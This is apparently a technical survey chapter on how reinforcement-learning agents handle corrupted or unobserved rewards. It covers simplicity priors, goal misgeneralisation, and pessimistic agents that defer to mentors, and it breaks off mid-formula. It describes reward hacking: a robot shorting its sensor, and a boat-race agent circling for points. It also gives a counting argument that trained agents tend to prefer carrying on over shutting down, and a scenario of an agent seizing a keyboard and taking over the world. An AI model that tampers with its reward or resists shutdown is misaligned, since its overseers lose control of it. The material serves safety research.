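In the examples so far, an agent that saw a reward could trust it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a *corruption function* maps the true reward to the observed one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game lost every race but got a high score by going in circles and hitting the same targets.

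Unlike noise, this error doesn't average out, however often the agent returns to the state. It also differs from an unobserved reward because the agent does see a number.

Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem showing that, without restrictions on the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. The earlier bound, that an agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible, comes from this theorem. The proof pairs each environment with a counterpart in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function cancels the change. The agent sees the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the cake reading may be the corrupt one.

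A simplicity prior usually breaks the tie in favour of "the true reward is whatever the signal says", which is a good guess for most states but not for the shower. Suppose the robot compares this hypothesis with "the true reward is a clean house, which the sensor measures unless it gets wet". Any program that predicts the robot's observations must already compute the sensor reading, so referring to that reading takes very few bits, like referring to the wall in the row of eight.

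Defining a clean house takes many more bits than defining the reward signal, and fully describing what the designer wants would take more still. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that human values are quite specific and that listing all the important ones is hard. If the signal hypothesis is 200 bits shorter than the clean-house hypothesis, a simplicity prior gives it 2²⁰⁰ times the weight. Both hypotheses predict a maximum reading in the shower, so going there doesn't change the ratio. AIXI doesn't consider the clean-house hypothesis at all, because it is defined to maximize observed reward.

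Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions, but the first set that Everitt and colleagues consider is not enough. They assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. With ten risky states, an agent that treats readings only as evidence about true rewards still loses 0.9 per step in the long run in the worst case. This is because the agent settles on one state after seeing all the readings, and the same readings are possible if that state has the lowest true reward, another has the highest, and only those two are corrupt.

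The agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward without entering that state. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q observations are wrong, so the majority is right.

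The proof relies on random wandering, so its time bound is very loose. For a version of the eight-state row with this kind of feedback, the bound is about 235 million steps.

Without such feedback, the agent can use *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the states with high readings instead of going to the highest. Suppose at most 1,000 of a million rooms have corrupt readings, and the agent settles in a random room with a reading of at least 0.97. Under the same assumptions about an easy environment, it loses at most about 0.06 reward per step. This works because accurate high readings greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

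### How many bits must a designer supply?

A designer could also try to describe the goal in more detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information that takes. The paper considers *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. In its model, the designer supplies a reward function in advance, and a highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises that function.

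The limit depends on three numbers:

- v is the lowest average true reward that the designer would accept as safe.
- u is roughly what the designer gets if the agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, it is the average true reward in that case plus half a standard deviation.
- p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that an agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The highest of these chances is p.

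Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where u is close to zero and v is not. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, but a very capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Their first theorem is

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(v, u)

where D(v, u) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. For v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits.

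The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The reward function then has to identify a good outcome in every group. Information about one group doesn't help identify a good outcome in another, so the total number of bits needed is the sum of the bits for each group.

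The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Knowing that one outcome is good therefore gives no information about any other, which rules out the patterns a simplicity prior is meant to find.

The second theorem allows some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards across groups. The formula is the same, except that p is now the highest chance of reaching any one group instead of any single outcome. If p were 1/10, the limit in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 40.

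Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps this much, arguing that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, where actions are deterministic and a group's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, p is no higher for a group than for a single outcome. Their argument seems too pessimistic for broad groups. For example, an agent can nearly always reach some outcome in which it switches itself off. If all such outcomes had the same reward, p would be close to 1 and the limit would be about 4 bits.

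The size of the limit is also uncertain. Four million bits is half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts for an agent that maintains a company's software. One outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to write down, and the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a trillion is good, about 40 bits are enough to identify one.

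A more general objection is that a designer never needs to supply more bits than a complete description of the true reward function. If a billion bits could describe human preferences, no correct lower limit could exceed a billion. The theorems therefore show that the task is impractical only if human preferences are extremely complex. That remains an open question, but assuming independent rewards presupposes that they are.

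The theorems also don't apply if the designer can correct the reward function while the agent is learning and acting. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying this case. They also prove that a less capable agent can be useful with very little information. Under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits, there is a reward function with which a sufficiently restrained agent does better than one that acts without any information.

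## What do trained neural networks do in states where they saw no reward?

Trained neural networks tend to extend the rewards they have seen to states that look similar. They favour simple functions, although nobody programs a simplicity prior into them. Which functions are simple depends on the network's design and on how the designer encodes its input. In experiments, this tendency let agents act well in states where they saw no rewards. It also led them to take actions with a hidden penalty, or to pursue something that had only accompanied the reward in training.

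### A built-in preference for simple functions

A neural network's output depends on many adjustable values, its *parameters*, which training changes to reduce errors on the training data. Large networks have enough parameters to fit almost any list of rewards, so the data alone don't determine what they predict elsewhere. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured which functions networks are most likely to compute before training. They studied functions that take seven binary digits and return a 0 or a 1. Each such function can represent an assignment of rewards, 0 or 1, to 128 states numbered in binary.

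In one experiment, researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and used the frequency of each function it computed as that function's prior weight. The weights fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is an estimate of the function's complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels the fall in their weights, so the network produced functions of high and low complexity about equally often.

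Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit the training data, and picking one at random does no better than chance. The trained networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues slightly weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the networks predicted simple functions much worse because complex functions are so numerous. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and each has weight 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K), then all functions of complexity 120 together have 1,024 times the weight of all functions of complexity 20.

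Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so K in these experiments is *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which is low when a function's list of outputs keeps repeating earlier parts of itself. This measure misses other kinds of patterns. The binary digits of π, for example, have high Lempel–Ziv complexity, although a short program can print them. For image data, Mingard and colleagues used a different substitute, an estimate of how dense the boundaries between predicted classes are.

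The training and test inputs in these experiments came from the same distribution, as in the Occam bound example where the building's rooms are chosen at random. The results therefore don't cover an agent that chooses where to go.

### Where the preference misleads

The preference for simple functions comes largely from the *activation function*, a fixed curve that each unit in a network applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares ReLU with new curves learned for particular tasks. The new curves barely helped with classifying images, but they clearly helped with predicting numerical values and with many tables of mixed data, where the better networks computed more complex functions. Predicting a reward often means predicting a numerical value,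 so a network's usual bias toward simple functions may be too strong for it.

Teney and colleagues also trained networks on collages that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. In training, either part was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied only on the digits. When only the photograph predicted the label, it scored no better than the 10 percent expected by chance. Another activation function made the network rely more on the photographs, but with enough training it again relied mainly on the digits.

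Their measure of complexity is *total variation*, the amount by which a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two data points. Total variation can rank hypotheses in the opposite order from description length. In the row of eight states, the rewards under hypothesis A, which alternate to the end, change seven times between state 1 and state 8. The rewards under hypothesis B, which alternate up to state 5 and are 0 after that, change four times. If a network receives the state's position as a single number, a preference for low total variation favours B and predicts a reward of 0 in state 6. If it receives the position in binary, the last digit alone determines the rewards under A, so A has the lower total variation.

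The rule a network learns can also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models a network as an MDL learner, which minimises the length of its rule plus the bits needed to encode the labels using that rule. For example, if a rule for classifying images by colour takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1, the shape rule gives the shorter total above 5,000 examples. A third rule, which memorises watermarks found only in the training environments, might take 12,100 bits and leave 0.05. It gives the shortest total above 200,000 examples. The learner therefore relies on shape only between 5,000 and 200,000 examples, and more data eventually make it less reliable in new environments. No amount of data causes a switch between rules that fit the data equally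 well, as hypotheses A and B do in states 1 to 5.

Marty and colleagues tested this with images of digits that contained all three kinds of clue, varying how informative and how complex the clues were. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those of trained networks. The networks switched gradually from relying on one kind of clue to another, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate rules uses only one kind.

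Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule by adding up the extra prediction loss a network incurs before it has learned the rule. A simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this length is computable, but the network acts as the description language. A different architecture can change which rules are shorter, and earlier training on related data can shorten the description of a complicated rule.

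### Watering plants without feedback

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested what a network predicts for rewards it can't observe. Their agent waters plants on a 10 by 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Each episode lasts 100 steps, and plants dry out at random. The grid has more than 10¹⁸ possible states, too many for a table of rewards, so a network called the *reward model* learns to predict the reward for each state and action. A second network uses these predictions to learn which actions to take.

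In a first experiment, the agent could see its reward at any step by taking a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it soon stopped doing this and still watered the plants correctly. As in the tests by Parisi and colleagues, agents that treated unseen rewards as zeros or skipped them did worse, and they kept taking the penalty on some or all steps.

In the second experiment, the agent saw rewards only in the left half of the room. It could also water plants in the right half, but got no feedback there. The environment is unsolvable in the formal sense given earlier, because the agent's observations cannot rule out that watering on the right is harmful. The agent still watered properly in both halves and earned nearly the same reward in each.

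This success doesn't contradict the formal result. The reward model applied the same rule in both halves, and the designers had made the rewards follow that rule in both. Centring the agent's view on its own position also helped, because a plant in the right half then looked much like one in the left half apart from the surrounding walls.

In the third experiment, the right half contained four cacti, and watering one carried an unseen penalty of 1. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though the two looked different in its input. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this *overgeneralisation*.

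The encoding may explain why a preference for short rules doesn't prevent the mistake. The input marked ordinary plants with the digits 1, 1, 0, cacti with 0, 1, 1 and bare floor with 0, 0, 0. In the left half, which had no cacti, "water dry things whose first digit is 1" and "water dry things whose second digit is 1" fit equally well. The rules are equally short, but an agent following the second would also water dry cacti.

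*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related trade-off for agents that group histories into abstract states. With fewer groups, the agent is less likely to encounter a group it rarely saw in training, but a coarse grouping may make the best policy impossible to represent. Grouping cacti with ordinary plants, for example, would have that effect.

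### Five hundred reward models

The left half of a fourth environment, the *botanical garden*, contained both ordinary plants and cacti, so the agent could learn that watering some plants is bad. The right half added four plants of new types, whose codes were the remaining combinations of the three digits.

With a single reward model, the agent watered one new type, coded 1, 0, 0, an average of 4.01 times per episode, about as often as it watered the ordinary plants in the right half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated this type as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code. The agent rarely or never watered the other four new types.

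To make the agent more cautious, they trained an *ensemble* of 500 reward models on the same data, each starting from different random parameters. The models should agree where the data determine the reward, but may differ elsewhere. The agent then improved its policy by repeatedly sampling ten of the models and maximising the average reward across the k models under which the policy did worst. With k = 10 this is the average across all ten models, and with k = 1 it is the lowest of the ten rewards. The table shows the average number of waterings per episode.

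| Plant | Single model | All 10 models | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New type 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New type 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The most cautious policy watered the 1, 0, 0 plants about a fifth as often as the single model did, but the size of this reduction is very uncertain. Across 30 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the single model was 0.81 to 8.02, with a lower end barely above the cautious policy's 0.75.

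Averaging all ten models accounted for most of the reduction, cutting the number from 4.01 to 1.23. Concentrating on the worst model brought it down to 0.75. This pessimism added some protection against unfamiliar plants, but modestly reduced the watering of ordinary ones, by about 12 percent.

An ensemble can help only if its members disagree. All 500 models had the same architecture and data, so they may be biased toward the same wrong estimates. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the ensemble only in the botanical garden, where the data included cacti, so the models could learn that some plants are harmful. In the earlier cactus environment, the data would have included no harmful plants.

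Longer training did not help either. In the first two environments, performance declined after roughly 5 to 7 million steps, and in the first the agent went back to accepting a penalty to see its rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to adapt.

### Learned rewards on new tasks

Measurements on other tasks also show large errors outside the training data. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) tested reward models on tasks including AlfWorld, a set of text-based household problems, and measured their error with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that can't affect which policy is best. Models trained on labelled examples were very accurate in their own domain, with an error of 0.212 in AlfWorld, but their error rose by 138 percent on average on tasks they had not seen.

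The paper's own method, StateFactory, predicts rewards from a description that breaks the state into parts. Its average error was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the best method that used a language model without such a description. This difference is small next to the increase in the supervised models' error. Describing the state in suitable parts may help for the same reason that the binary numbering helps in the row of eight.

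In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a reward function learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to states that contain modelling clay, even if the clay plays the same role in the task.

Networks can also generalise too little. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang et al., 2023) studied rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations. A common approach, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, trains the reward to separate the expert's behaviour from other behaviour. In a task where the agent had to reach the centre of a plane, the reward learned this way was high only near the demonstrated paths, so an agent that started elsewhere got little indication of which way to go.

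Szot and colleagues instead adjusted the reward until an agent trained on it behaved like the expert. The agent explores during training, so the reward must also guide it when it leaves the expert's paths. On two robotic tasks, this more than doubled the success rate in difficult new situations. The two methods can use the same network and demonstrations, so the training objective affects the rewards in unvisited states as much as any preference for simplicity does.

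### Policies that absorb a goal

Many agents do not learn a separate reward model. Training adjusts their policy directly, so any assumption about rewards in new states is implicit in their behaviour.

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward.

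"Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a *proxy* goal like "go right" when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for example because it uses simpler features or provides more frequent rewards. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved behaviour in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the altered levels without any reward information there.

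A policy can also misgeneralise when the agent has seen all the relevant rewards. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though this brought no extra reward. An agent that planned with a correct reward model would assign no reward to keys by themselves. The trained policy had instead learned to collect them, which had been useful when they were scarce.

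The agent's internal value estimates do not reliably predict its behaviour either. Langosco and colleagues found that the component of the CoinRun agents that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the component that estimated values.

### Which features does a network carry over?

An agent trained to reach a red cross may later prefer red objects or crosses. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape.

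In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger set of tests. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then recorded which object each agent reached first in 276 different pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The results depended on how readily the network picked up each feature. Description length in an ordinary language would not have predicted either result, because neither "go to the cross" nor "go to the red object" is obviously the shorter rule.

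The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent. In 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, since each training maze in these runs contained only one object.

Many agents trained on two goals in sequence continued to value features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore produce quite different preferences. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to a fixed set of reward hypotheses would end up with the same weights in either order, because the rule multiplies the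 same factors. So a simplicity prior alone can't describe these networks.

Brown and Young built a simpler model that takes the order of the training stages into account. It keeps a few numbers, such as the value of each feature, and updates them by simulating the stages in sequence. Its predictions were accurate, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

### Counting the goals that fit

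Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what one can predict about a trained agent from the goals that fit its training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all reward functions under which the agent acts optimally in the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

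They consider an agent that enters a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward it collects once. Carrying on leads to other unvisited states, n of which the agent can visit often enough that its discounted number of visits to that state exceeds 1. For example, if the agent first reaches a state five steps after it could have shut down and then returns every ten steps, the discounted number of visits is 9.9 with a discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is only 0.91, so the state doesn't qualify.

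Suppose a training-compatible goal makes shutting down optimal. The final state must then have a higher reward than any of the n states, since the agent could collect their rewards more than once. Swapping the final state's reward with that of any one of the n states makes carrying on better. The swap affects only unvisited states, so the new goal still fits the training data. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour carrying on, and no two swaps produce the same goal. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore favour carrying on, or 90 percent if n = 9.

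To turn this count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't return from the new state to any training state. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

The uniform draw is the same assumption as the uniform prior in the row of eight, and replacing it with a simplicity prior removes most of the result. An exchanged goal usually has a longer description, such as "the original goal, but with the rewards of the final state and state number i exchanged". Picking out one of n states takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the instruction takes a fixed number c. Each exchanged goal is therefore guaranteed only 1/(n × 2ᶜ) of the original's weight, and all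 n of them together only 1/2ᶜ, regardless of the number of states. For n = 1,000 and c = 10, the guaranteed probability of carrying on falls from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent.

This is only a lower bound, and the real probability could be much higher. A very simple goal might give every unvisited state the same positive reward. An agent with that goal would keep running rather than shut down, because it could collect the reward repeatedly. A goal would have to single out the final state to make shutting down optimal, and that takes extra bits unless training provided a reason to do so.

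The direction reverses if the simple pattern is a negative reward. In Brown and Young's mazes, every step that didn't reach the goal gave a reward of −0.1. An agent that expected this penalty to continue in the new states, with no goal in reach, would do better to shut down. With simplicity weights, the prediction depends on which pattern the agent learned in training, and counting the possible goals can't show which one that was.

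### Training where the policy does worst

If designers can create new training situations, they can look for ones where a proxy goal fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal performs badly on the true goal in that level.

Suppose a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner gets the full reward of 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest, so it loses only 0.01 on average. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this one, which will then almost always fail if the cheese is rarely in the corner after training. By the first theorem, standard training allows a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal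 (here, the corner) and bad for the true goal (the cheese) after deployment if the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the tolerated loss.

*Minimax regret* training optimizes a policy's worst case instead of its average. An adversary chooses the levels in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the policy learns to reduce this shortfall, called regret. The corner policy has a regret of 1 in some levels, so the adversary keeps choosing them. In the basic setting, the policy observes which level it is in, so a perfect policy has zero regret in every level. This gives the second theorem, that a policy within 0.02 of this minimum loses at most 0.02 in return on average under any mix of the available levels.

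The method gets the agent to visit the situations in question and observe the rewards there, rather than estimating rewards that the agent can't observe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward signal is reliable there. The method would not have helped with the cacti, since no reward was visible in the right half of the room.

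Their experiments used three grid worlds, one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Standard training misgeneralised in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, while about 1 percent was enough in the dish world. The 2 percent of levels with randomly placed coins that improved results in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

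The regret-based methods kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and returned to them often. In the world with cheese in a corner, all of these methods worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced combination also altered existing levels and used the best possible return for each. It was robust in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. If the alterations could create distinguishing levels, training could succeed even when there were none at the start.

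Outside such simple worlds, the best possible return is usually unknown. The practical version estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in a level. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely happened to achieve a high return in distinguishing levels, so the estimate was unreliable, and the method that altered levels did worse than standard training.

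## Can an agent be made cautious about states it has not visited?

An agent with a broad simplicity prior gives some weight to the possibility that the next new thing it does will end in disaster. If that possibility affects its decisions enough, the agent avoids the new thing or hands control to a *mentor*, a trusted policy that can be a person or a program. Researchers have proved that one such agent will, with high probability, not be the first to cause an event with a short description, and that another will not do so with certainty. The same caution keeps these agents from being the first to cause good events and may leave them dependent on a mentor for a very long time.

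### Planning for the worst plausible environment

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose hypotheses are whole environments, like AIXI's. At each step, the agent takes environments in order of current weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then scores each policy by its lowest value in any of those environments and chooses the policy with the highest score, much as the cautious ensembles of reward models did.

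In the row of eight states, hypothesis A (the rewards alternate to the end) has 89 percent of the weight after the first five visits, and hypothesis B (the rewards are 0 after state 5) has 6 percent. Suppose the agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 each round or move to state 6. If β is 0.85, the agent plans only for A and moves. If β is 0.9, it also plans for B, under which moving earns nothing, so it takes the 0.6.

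On its own, the more pessimistic agent would never learn whether B is true, so Cohen and Hutter let it ask a mentor to choose the action. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws an environment and a model of the mentor's policy, according to their current weights. It asks the mentor when that policy would be worth more in that environment than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0.

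Suppose the agent knows that the mentor would enter state 6 every round, and that the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent has a 93 percent chance of drawing an environment in which the mentor's policy is worth 1, which is 0.4 more than the agent's own worst case. The margin is below 0.4 in a fifth of cases, so the agent asks the mentor in about 19 percent of rounds. If the mentor finds a reward of 1 in state 6, that refutes B, and the agent starts going there by itself.

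Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually has at least as high a value as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses, and that actual rewards always exceed some small positive number. In the proof, they suppose that the mentor's policy keeps looking better by some fixed amount. The agent would then keep asking and learn what follows the mentor's actions over longer and longer periods. Any remaining advantage would lie so far in the future that discounting makes it negligible.

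The agent doesn't just copy its mentor. If the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns *events*, which are conditions that a program can check from the history and the latest action, such as "the agent has just moved to state 6". For an event E, Cohen and Hutter imagine an environment that behaves like the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. This disaster environment has some fraction c of the true environment's prior weight. Observations before E don't change that ratio, because the two environments behave the same until then.

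As long as the agent plans for the disaster environment, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another action, or asks the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. It can be the first to cause E only if the disaster environment has lost so much weight that the agent no longer plans for it. If the true environment has prior weight w, the probability of this is at most

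(1 − β) / (c × w)

For w = 2⁻²⁰ and c = 2⁻¹⁰, 1 − β must be less than about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to keep the probability below 5 percent. If the agent first watches its mentor long enough for the true environment to have half the weight, 1 − β can be as large as 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Designers need a limit on the computing time and memory required to recognise the event they fear, so that they can give the agent a class of environments that includes the corresponding disaster. They don't need to know how to define the event, but the more complex it is, the closer β has to be to 1.

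In a 2020 post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives a more intuitive case for the design. An advanced agent might consider both the hypothesis that its rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are and the hypothesis that they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis would take over the world, if it could, to control the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also plans for the operator hypothesis expects little reward from a takeover, because the operators would be unhappy.

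Cohen thinks this kind of good behaviour needs much less pessimism than the theorem does. Whether that is true depends on how the description lengths compare. In the earlier example of a household robot, the hypothesis about its reward signal was 200 bits shorter than the one about a clean house. With only these two hypotheses, the robot would plan for the clean-house one only if 1 − β were no more than about 2⁻²⁰⁰.

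Cohen also doubts that an agent pessimistic enough for people to trust would be very useful, since it might never do much better than a human. A commenter on the post points out that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent is cautious without a worst-case rule. Like AIXI, it maximises expected reward under a universal mixture. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. If the predicted value of the agent's best policy falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Actual values are never negative, so such a prediction means the agent takes seriously the possibility of a disaster unlike anything it has experienced.

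For a one-step version in the row of eight, suppose the agent cares only about the next reward and L is 100. Add an 11-bit hypothesis D, "as A up to state 5, then −100". D fits the five observed rewards and has a weight of 8, which raises the total from 288 to 296. Hypotheses with a combined weight of 268 still give state 6 a reward of 1, so the expected reward there is

(268 × 1 − 8 × 100) / 296 ≈ −1.8

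D has less than 3 percent of the weight, but that is enough to change the decision. The table shows how the choice depends on L, assuming D takes 11 bits in each case.

| L | Expected reward in state 6 | If the agent can take 0.6 instead | If it has no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | Moves to state 6 | Moves to state 6 |
| 20 | 0.36 | Takes the 0.6 | Moves to state 6 |
| 100 | −1.80 | Takes the 0.6 | Hands over to the mentor |

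The agent hands over only when all its options look bad. With a safe alternative available, it simply avoids state 6.

Specifying −L takes only a few bits, however large L is, because it can be described as the lowest reward in the prior. An earlier section described how very large possible losses made an agent's choices erratic, but here the designer uses the same effect to make the agent cautious. The agent's avoidance of new states resembles the effect of a dogmatic prior, except that a mentor can refute D by entering state 6.

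Mentors also do the exploring, so the agent avoids the danger of trying everything itself. At step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and keeps control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9, the probability at step one million is 1 percent, and the mentor keeps control for about 23 steps.

### Stopping complexity

The agent is most cautious about disasters that a short program could time to begin now. *Stopping complexity*, introduced by Vovk and Pavlovic, is the length of the shortest such program. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain it with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit number N" requires about log₂ N bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is short, however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" doesn't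 count, because a driver passing that exit doesn't yet know it is the last one.

The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end without reading further. In the row, the program "halt on first reaching state 6" is the same length whether the agent gets there after ten rounds or a million. A long, complicated history can therefore have a low stopping complexity if something easy to describe has just happened for the first time.

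Each program halts at most once along a given sequence, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. Andreev and colleagues note that fewer than 2ⁿ beginnings of any infinite sequence can therefore have a stopping complexity below n.

Ebtekar and Cohen also define the *stopping probability* S(h) of a history h as the sum of 2^(−length(q)) over all programs q that halt exactly at the end of h. The sum includes a term for the shortest such program, so S(h) is at least 2^(−stopping complexity of h).

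### Why a new event triggers the handover

Let E be an event that a program of K(E) bits can check, and suppose E first happens at the end of history h. Adding a fixed number of bits gives a program that runs this check after every step and halts as soon as it succeeds. The stopping complexity of h is therefore at most K(E) plus a constant.

A stopping program q can turn any ordinary hypothesis p into one that predicts a disaster. The combined program runs both and outputs the observations and rewards from p until q halts. From then on, it gives a reward of −L at every step. If the instructions for combining them take i bits, its weight is

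2^(−i) × 2^(−length(q)) × (weight of p)

Before q halts, the combined program makes the same predictions as p, so the data cannot lower its weight relative to p's.

The universal mixture contains such a combination for every p that fits the data and every q that halts at the end of h. Together, they have at least a fraction m = 2^(−i) × S(h) of the current weight. The agent receives −L forever if one of them is true, and at most 1 per step otherwise. With values scaled by 1 − γ as before, its predicted value is therefore at most

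(1 − m) × 1 − m × L = 1 − (L + 1)m

This is −1 or less whenever (L + 1)m is at least 2, and the mentor then takes over.

The same calculation applies just before the event. If an action would make E happen for the first time, its predicted value is −1 or less. If the agent is still in control, its best action has a value above −1, so it chooses something else. The result is that, for some constant C that doesn't depend on E, an agent with

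L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

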